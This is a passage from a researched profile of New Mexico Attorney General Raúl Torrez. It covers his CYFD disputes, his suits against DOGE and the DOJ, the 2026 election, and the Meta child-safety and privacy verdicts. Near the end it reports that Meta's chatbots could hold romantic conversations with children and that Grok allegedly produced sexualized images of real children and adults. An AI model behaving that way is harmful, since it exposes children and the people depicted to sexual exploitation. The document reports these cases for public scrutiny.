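In 2025 legislators tried again with House Bill 5, which created an Office of the Child Advocate to investigate complaints about CYFD and placed it under the NMDOJ for administrative purposes. Lujan Grisham signed it, but in her message to the House she called it "a thinly-disguised vendetta" by a legislature angry about her crime proposals, and said that an earlier version would have helped Torrez and the legislature intimidate CYFD's staff (New Mexico governor's office, 2025). She also vetoed part of the new office's funding. Torrez's chief of staff told the Albuquerque Journal that Torrez made up the shortfall from his department's budget.

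On April 8, 2026, Torrez published a report of more than 200 pages on an investigation he had opened after Jaydun Garcia, a 16-year-old in state custody, killed himself. The report accuses CYFD of returning children to dangerous parents because it valued reunifying families above safety. Torrez said that 14 children had died in state custody in two years. He also announced a lawsuit alleging that CYFD had used confidentiality laws to withhold records from his investigators and to frighten employees and families out of speaking (Source NM, *New Mexico AG releases blistering report, announces lawsuit against state child welfare*, 2026). Senate Bill 426, at least as introduced, would have overridden those laws for his civil rights investigators.

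CYFD and the governor said that the failures were in the past and that the agency had already acted on each of the eight problems Torrez identified. The agency also complained that it had not seen the findings before the public did, according to NM Political Report's *CYFD, governor dispute DOJ findings, say reforms already underway*.

NCCPR (2026), a national advocacy group that campaigns against needlessly taking children from their families, raised a different objection. It argued that the report's own evidence pointed to an overwhelmed and poorly trained workforce, and that pressure to remove more children would only add to the workload. The group also disputed Torrez's statistics. He had linked the rise in makeshift placements, such as nights in offices, to a period when fewer children were entering foster care, but NCCPR said the rise came when more were entering. If it is right about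 the timing, the figures weaken the case for removing more children, though they would not excuse the individual deaths.

Torrez sued CYFD again on July 28, 2026. He alleged that its staff had taken custody of a neglected teenage boy, dropped the case weeks later, driven the boy to a bridge in El Paso and told him to walk into Mexico alone to find his deported mother. The Office of the Child Advocate had already reviewed the case and found probable violations of the boy's constitutional rights. CYFD said that the boy was safe with his mother, that Mexican officials had assessed his welfare and that the agency would respond to the suit in court (Bowling, 2026, *New Mexico AG sues CYFD over reports that staff instructed foster teen*). That month, Torrez's department gave legislators 50 proposals for reforming the agency.

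### Suits against the federal government

Torrez has also led other states in legal action against the Trump administration. On February 13, 2025, New Mexico and 13 other states sued over Elon Musk's role in the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the White House project that was dismissing federal workers and cancelling grants. The Constitution's Appointments Clause requires the Senate's consent for senior federal officers, and the states argued that Musk, whom the Senate had never confirmed, was using such an officer's powers. They asked the court to cancel his past actions and stop him from giving orders outside DOGE. "The American people did not vote for chaos," Torrez said at the press conference, as quoted in KRWG's *New Mexico and 13 other states file lawsuit* (2025).

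Judge Tanya Chutkan refused an emergency order five days later. She thought the constitutional claim was serious but that the states had not shown they faced immediate and irreparable harm. In March she allowed them to request documents and written answers from Musk and DOGE. The US Justice Department appealed and won a pause that lasted until July, arguing the order was too broad and intruded on the presidency. Meanwhile, in May, Chutkan let most of the case go forward but removed President Trump as a defendant, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *New Mexico v. Musk*. Torrez called that ruling "an important milestone".

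By then Musk was leaving the government. The states stopped seeking a preliminary order in June and withdrew the suit on December 15, 2025. They gave the judge no reason, but the Arizona attorney general's office told Bloomberg Government (*State Officials End Case Over Elon Musk’s US Government Role*, 2025) that Musk had abandoned the project and it had essentially collapsed. The Justice Department considered any constitutional claims about Musk moot, meaning that a court had nothing left to decide. In March 2026 Chutkan allowed four nonprofit groups to continue with similar claims in a related case. New Mexico's own suit led to a favorable early ruling but no order restraining Musk.

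Torrez sued the US Justice Department in August 2026 for a narrower purpose, to obtain the federal files on the financier and sex offender Jeffrey Epstein without redactions. His office is conducting a criminal investigation into Zorro Ranch, a New Mexico property that Epstein once owned. Torrez said that federal prosecutors had stonewalled at least ten requests in three months (Boyd, 2026, *NM attorney general sues DOJ over unredacted Epstein files*). State prosecutors generally cannot force a federal agency to obey a state subpoena, so a federal lawsuit is often their only recourse. The Justice Department can cite victims' privacy as a reason to redact files it releases to the public, but that reason is weaker when another prosecutor requests them.

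### The 2026 election

Torrez and his Republican opponent, Sam Kane, ran unopposed in their primaries. Kane had worked as a personal injury lawyer in Las Cruces for more than 20 years. According to Stateside (2026), a government affairs firm, he called himself a constitutional conservative and wanted to focus on the most harmful crimes, especially those connected with methamphetamine and fentanyl. He also proposed working more closely with the police and offering more programs for young people at risk of offending.

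Kane mainly accused Torrez of using the office to build a national reputation. In a statement that the Republican Party of New Mexico (2026) published in August, he said Torrez had named his department after the federal one and drawn the state into "fight after fight with Washington". He also objected to the state's use of Motley Rice, a South Carolina firm, in its case against Meta. The firm stood to collect up to $68 million from verdicts worth $942 million. Kane said Torrez had promised in 2022 to build up his own staff and rarely hire outside firms, and that the money should have gone to New Mexico lawyers.

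The contingency fee would be about 7% of the verdicts, and the firm risked earning nothing if the state lost. That makes the arrangement easier to defend on cost, but it doesn't address the point about the promise, since Torrez had campaigned on expanding the office's capacity for consumer cases.

Shortly before the election, Kane said he would put crime and public safety first and pay more attention to local matters than to prominent national ones (Montaño, 2026, *Kane says he’d be more focused on local issues as Attorney General*). Colón and Gay had also wanted the office to do more criminal work. All three faced the difficulty that an attorney general can add only a limited amount to the work of district attorneys.

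In KUNM's *Torrez highlights his experience as Attorney General and active litigation strategy* (2026), Torrez answered by pointing to his experience and presenting his active litigation as proof of his effort for New Mexicans. This was a change of emphasis from 2022, when he campaigned as a courtroom prosecutor. His office still did criminal work, including undercover operations to arrest online predators, according to NAAG.

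On November 3, 2026, Torrez won re-election with 454,231 votes (63.0%) to Kane's 266,487 (37.0%). Torrez received more than 65,000 more votes than in 2022, while Kane received about 47,500 fewer than Gay had that year. Total turnout in the race rose by about 18,000.

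## How child online safety became a priority of the office

In his first year as attorney general, while he was still arguing with the governor over child welfare, Torrez opened an investigation of Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram. He sued the company in December 2023, and much of his office's best-known work since then has targeted technology companies.

### What prompted the investigation

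Torrez gave his fullest account of the case's origin to Hendrix (2024), in *New Mexico Attorney General Raúl Torrez on His Lawsuit Against Meta*. When he handled Internet Crimes Against Children cases in the 2000s, offenders mostly swapped images over file-sharing networks, in what he called "the darker corners of the internet". As attorney general, he got back in touch with people who still did that work and learned that predators now looked for children on the most popular social networks, which he called "a bit of a revelation". He chose Meta first because of its reach and design, and complained in particular that it let adults message minors who did not know them. Meta replied that it had announced new limits on such messages in January 2024.

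He sounded less surprised when he spoke to Duffy early in 2024 for *He prosecuted child sex predators. Now, he’s going after Meta*. He said he had known "for a number of years" about offenders who contacted children through Meta's platforms, and that only the scale surprised him. He also said that working at GovWorks, the startup he joined after Harvard, had left him with a low opinion of Silicon Valley's ethics.

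Both accounts start from Torrez's own experience, but dated sources show that other officials and the press were examining Instagram before he sued. His predecessor, Hector Balderas, had already joined a nationwide investigation of Instagram's effects on children and young adults, according to the New Mexico Department of Justice. In June 2023 The Wall Street Journal reported that Instagram was connecting a "vast pedophile network", and two US senators demanded answers from Meta, according to *Blumenthal & Blackburn Demand Meta Answer for Instagram's Failures to Protect Children*, from the Office of Senator Richard Blumenthal. When Torrez sued that December, the Rio Rancho Observer's *‘Not safe spaces for children’* described work done over "the past few months". His investigation therefore probably began after the Journal's article, though nothing shows that the article prompted it.

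In October 2023, 33 attorneys general jointly sued Meta over harm to young people's mental health. Torrez did not join them because he thought people misunderstood the risk of sexual exploitation, and because his office had the experience to investigate it undercover.

### The December 2023 complaint

Torrez filed the suit in state court in Santa Fe on December 5, 2023, according to Digital Policy Alert's *New Mexico Attorney General's Office filed consumer protection lawsuit against Meta Platforms*. The defendants included several Meta subsidiaries and chief executive Mark Zuckerberg personally.

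His investigators had set up Facebook and Instagram profiles that posed as young teenagers. The investigators reported that the platforms showed these accounts sexually suggestive material and that some users urged the supposed teenagers to send pornographic images of themselves. One profile belonged to "Issa Bee", a fictional 13-year-old who posted about losing a baby tooth and starting seventh grade. Users sent her pictures and videos of genitalia, and one man offered her $5,000 a week to be his "sugar baby".

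The investigators gave Issa Bee a birth year of 2002, so Facebook's systems treated her as 21. Only what she wrote indicated that she was supposed to be a child. That weakens the account as evidence about Meta's protections for teenagers, which mostly depended on the age a user entered. It is better evidence that the company failed to notice an obvious child whose account had an adult's birth date, and many real children lie about their age.

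The state's other evidence came from Meta's internal documents. In a 2021 presentation, the company estimated that 100,000 children a day were sexually harassed on its platforms. The figure became public in January 2024 in a less redacted version of the complaint, in which the state accused Meta of a "historical reluctance" to keep children safe (Associated Press, 2024). Meta said the state had relied on "selective quotes and cherry-picked documents".

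Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a 1996 federal law, generally protects websites from liability for what their users post. Torrez's lawsuit against Meta therefore focused on what the company itself told the public and how it designed its products, rather than on what predators posted.

Their first claim was under the Unfair Practices Act, New Mexico's consumer protection law, which bars businesses from misleading customers about anything that would affect their decision to buy or use a product. Torrez told Hendrix that the law's most common targets were car dealers who hid a car's accident history. In this case, the state compared Meta's public assurances about safety with what its employees knew and how its products worked. Each willful violation can cost a company up to $5,000.

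The second claim was public nuisance, which Torrez had also used against the New Mexico Civil Guard. The state argued that Meta had created a condition harmful to thousands of residents, partly because its systems recommended abuse material and predators' accounts to minors. A judge who finds a public nuisance can order the defendant to change its conduct and pay to repair the harm. Torrez said he cared more about the changes in conduct than about the money.

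Meta moved the case to federal court, but Judge Margaret Strickland sent it back in February 2024, according to Legal Newsline's *Judge* (2024). In May the state court rejected Meta's argument that Section 230 barred the suit, though it dismissed Zuckerberg as a defendant.

### Undercover arrests and the suit against Snap

That same month Torrez announced the arrests of three people after Operation MetaPhile, a months-long investigation in which his department ran decoy accounts posing as underage users. He said the method resembled that of the criminal investigations he had organized 20 years earlier. The operation's name linked the arrests to his civil case, and he was open about wanting to influence the public. He told Hendrix that policymakers, teachers and parents needed to see that the boundary between meeting a predator online and meeting one in person was "paper thin".

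The arrests support Torrez's claim that predators use Meta's platforms, but they are much weaker evidence that Meta's design makes the problem worse, which the state also had to show.

In September 2024 Torrez sued Snap, the company behind Snapchat, an app best known for disappearing messages. NAAG groups this suit with the one against Meta, as actions against companies for "enabling online abuse". His investigators had again used a decoy account, this time posing as a 14-year-old girl, and the state alleged that predators used the app to get sexual images from children and then blackmail them. Snap objected that the investigators themselves had sent friend requests to suspicious accounts and then blamed the company for what followed. If so, the decoy account is weak evidence of what an ordinary child would encounter on the app.

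### The verdict and the public nuisance order

The Meta case went to trial in two phases in 2026. In March, a jury found the company liable on all counts under the Unfair Practices Act and set a penalty of $375 million, equal to the maximum for 75,000 violations. Jurors found that Meta had knowingly harmed children's mental health and concealed what it knew about sexual exploitation, according to the Associated Press' *New Mexico attorney general hopes Meta ruling leads to Big Tech review* (2026).

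Judge Bryan Biedscheid then heard three weeks of testimony on the nuisance claim, without a jury. Meta argued that a public nuisance must interfere with a "public right", such as access to air or water, and that it had not interfered with one. It also said that young New Mexicans use other companies' platforms. On August 6 Biedscheid ruled for the state. KSL's *Meta ordered to pay $567M in New Mexico* reports that he compared Meta to a factory whose pollution spreads beyond its walls, because families, schools, hospitals and the police have to deal with the harm to children.

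He ordered Meta to pay another $567 million. Of this, $420 million is for treating young people, and the rest is for prevention, screening and other costs over five years. State legislators will decide how to distribute it. Meta must also make changes under a decree that lasts five years. The main ones are:

- monthly limits on teenagers' use of Facebook and Instagram, and restrictions on notifications
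- tighter controls on contact between adults and minors
- better age checks, and the deletion of accounts and personal data belonging to children under 13
- closer review of reports of child sexual abuse
- safeguards on Meta's AI chatbots
- on-screen information about safety tools and an education campaign in New Mexico, both subject to the state's review

Torrez called the ruling "a blueprint" for other states and countries. More than 40 states and over 1,300 school districts have filed nuisance suits against social media companies, but courts disagree about how far nuisance law goes. In 2021 Oklahoma's Supreme Court threw out a $465 million opioid judgment against Johnson & Johnson, ruling that nuisance law did not cover the making and selling of a legal product. New Mexico's courts do not have to follow that decision, though Meta's objection about public rights is similar to the Oklahoma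 court's reasoning.

The age checks also raise a privacy problem, because Meta will have to estimate ages partly by using AI to examine who people's friends are and what they post. Civil liberties groups such as the Electronic Frontier Foundation have long opposed laws that require age checks, because companies then need more information about everyone, including adults. The remedy is awkward for New Mexico, which was about to put Meta on trial for mishandling personal data.

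When Hendrix asked about resistance to his position on encryption, Torrez dismissed the privacy argument. He said that judges already review search warrants, and that he did not believe a company that makes money from its users' data was trying to protect them. But when a service uses end-to-end encryption, the company cannot read the messages itself, so it cannot hand over readable copies even under a warrant.

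The two awards total $942 million, about six days of Meta's 2025 profit, and Meta's share price hardly moved. The required changes will probably matter more to the company than the payment. Meta said it would appeal. It can ask to delay payment until the appeal ends, but would owe interest if it lost.

### The privacy case

A much larger penalty came from a case Torrez inherited, which was not about child safety. Balderas sued Facebook on January 21, 2021, over Cambridge Analytica, a political consulting firm that had obtained data from about 87 million Facebook profiles through a personality quiz. The firm used the data to target advertisements for clients including Donald Trump's 2016 campaign. Balderas chose to sue alone instead of joining other states, according to KANW (2026).

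Soon after Torrez took office, Meta told the state that its $725 million settlement with Facebook users would "extinguish" New Mexico's claims, which the state's lawyers disputed (Fortune, 2023). They took the case to trial in September 2026.

On September 25, jurors found that 26 of 29 statements by the company and its leaders were misleading. The statements concerned privacy, hate speech and misinformation, among other subjects. For each statement, the jury counted one violation for every New Mexican it might have reached, which for some statements was the state's whole population of 2.1 million. The total was about 43.9 million violations, which at $5,000 each made the maximum penalty about $219.5 billion.

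Judge Francis Mathew ruled on October 21 that state law justified the full amount, but he reduced it to $25 billion, or about $570 per violation. According to *'No corporation is too powerful'* (Hendricks, 2026), Mathew found that Facebook kept making promises after its own employees warned that it could not keep them. The company had promised to tell users when apps misused their data, but told them about only two apps out of thousands.

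The state had asked for $35 billion to $40 billion, and Meta had argued for no more than $3.45 billion. Meta's lawyers said a huge penalty would violate the right to due process and the protections against excessive fines in the state and US constitutions. They also objected that the state had never shown that any New Mexican saw the statements, relied on them or suffered harm. MediaPost's *Meta Blasts New Mexico Request For $40 Billion Fine* (2026) quotes a filing in which they warned that legitimate businesses would "flee New Mexico in droves".

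Several law professors expect the amount to fall. In *Meta has strong chance of getting $25 billion New Mexico penalty slashed* (Knauth and Novak Jones, 2026), Peter Ormerod of Villanova University said the weakest point was counting violations without proof that a particular person saw a statement. Eric Goldman of Santa Clara University suspected duplicate counting and asked how many times one company could fool the same person. Daryl Lim of Penn State Dickinson Law cautioned that the penalty would not be overturned for its size alone, since the law allows a penalty for each willful violation.

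The jury's total equals about 1.7 million people per statement, but New Mexico had only 1.4 million active Facebook users. Counting only those users would not save Meta much. Twenty-six statements to 1.4 million people make 36.4 million violations, which would still cost nearly $21 billion at $570 each. Requiring proof that each person had seen a statement could reduce the figure far more.

Torrez expects an appeal to last three or four years. Interest at 15% adds about $3.75 billion a year, so a judgment upheld in full after four years would total about $40 billion. The money would go to school construction and other capital projects. Mathew has not yet decided whether to appoint the independent monitor the state wants.

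Other states settled their Cambridge Analytica claims, but reports of the amount conflict. Hendricks gives the total as $459 million for 46 states and two territories, while ABC News' *Meta ordered to pay New Mexico $25 billion for deceiving users* (2026) puts it at $18 billion for 48 states. The average is less than $10 million each by Hendricks's figure and $375 million by ABC's. Even the $3.45 billion that Meta argued for would give New Mexico far more than either average. Torrez's decision to go to trial may therefore bring the state more money than settling would have, even if the appeals courts remove most of the penalty.

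### AI chatbots and new laws

In August 2024 Torrez told Hendrix that his staff and outside technical advisers were drafting AI rules for New Mexico because Congress was moving too slowly. Biedscheid's order in the Meta case, issued two years later, requires the company to stop children in New Mexico from having "romantic or sexualized" exchanges with its chatbots, and to stop adults there from using them to simulate or discuss sexual contact with a child. Reuters had reported in 2025 on internal documents showing that Meta's chatbots could have romantic conversations with children. Torrez called the chatbot limits one of the most important parts of the ruling.

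On December 1, 2026, four weeks after his re-election, he sued Elon Musk and the companies behind Grok, the chatbot made by Musk's company xAI. In its 83-page complaint, described in *New Mexico sues Elon Musk, xAI over Grok images of children* (Willis, 2026), the state alleges that Grok produced dozens of pornographic or sexualized images of real New Mexican adults and children without their knowledge. It also alleges that the defendants ignored repeated warnings from employees, testers and users, and advertised Grok's ability to make "spicy" content that other AI models would not produce.

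The state is asking for $5,000 for each willful violation of the Unfair Practices Act and for the defendants to give up their profits, according to Bot Mutiny's *New Mexico Sues Musk and xAI Over Grok* (2026). No court has ruled on the allegations. The suit extends Torrez's campaign to children who may never have used Grok, since anyone with a photograph of a child could ask it for an altered version. Section 230 may also be less useful to xAI than to a social network, because Grok generates the images itself.

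Virginia, Oregon and eight other states had taken legal action against AI platforms over child safety before Torrez acted, according to Anadolu Agency's *Mexico sues Elon Musk, xAI over Grok child sexual abuse material* (2026).

Torrez mainly wants Congress to change Section 230. He believes social networks would have designed their algorithms differently, and listened to their own whistleblowers, if they had been liable for what users posted. He also supported the federal children's online safety bills being discussed in 2024 and was content for the Federal Trade Commission to enforce them. So far he has won in the trial court without any change to Section 230, but Meta can claim immunity again on appeal.

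He also wants state legislators to rewrite the Unfair Practices Act in their next session. The limit of $5,000 per violation has not risen in more than 50 years, and he says the law "was built for a totally different economy". Adjusted for inflation, the $375 million penalty would have been about $3 billion, which implies a limit of around $40,000 per violation. In the privacy case, that limit would have allowed a penalty of about $1.76 trillion. Mathew thought even the current maximum was too high to impose in full, so legislators may need to decide how courts should count violations before they raise the limit.
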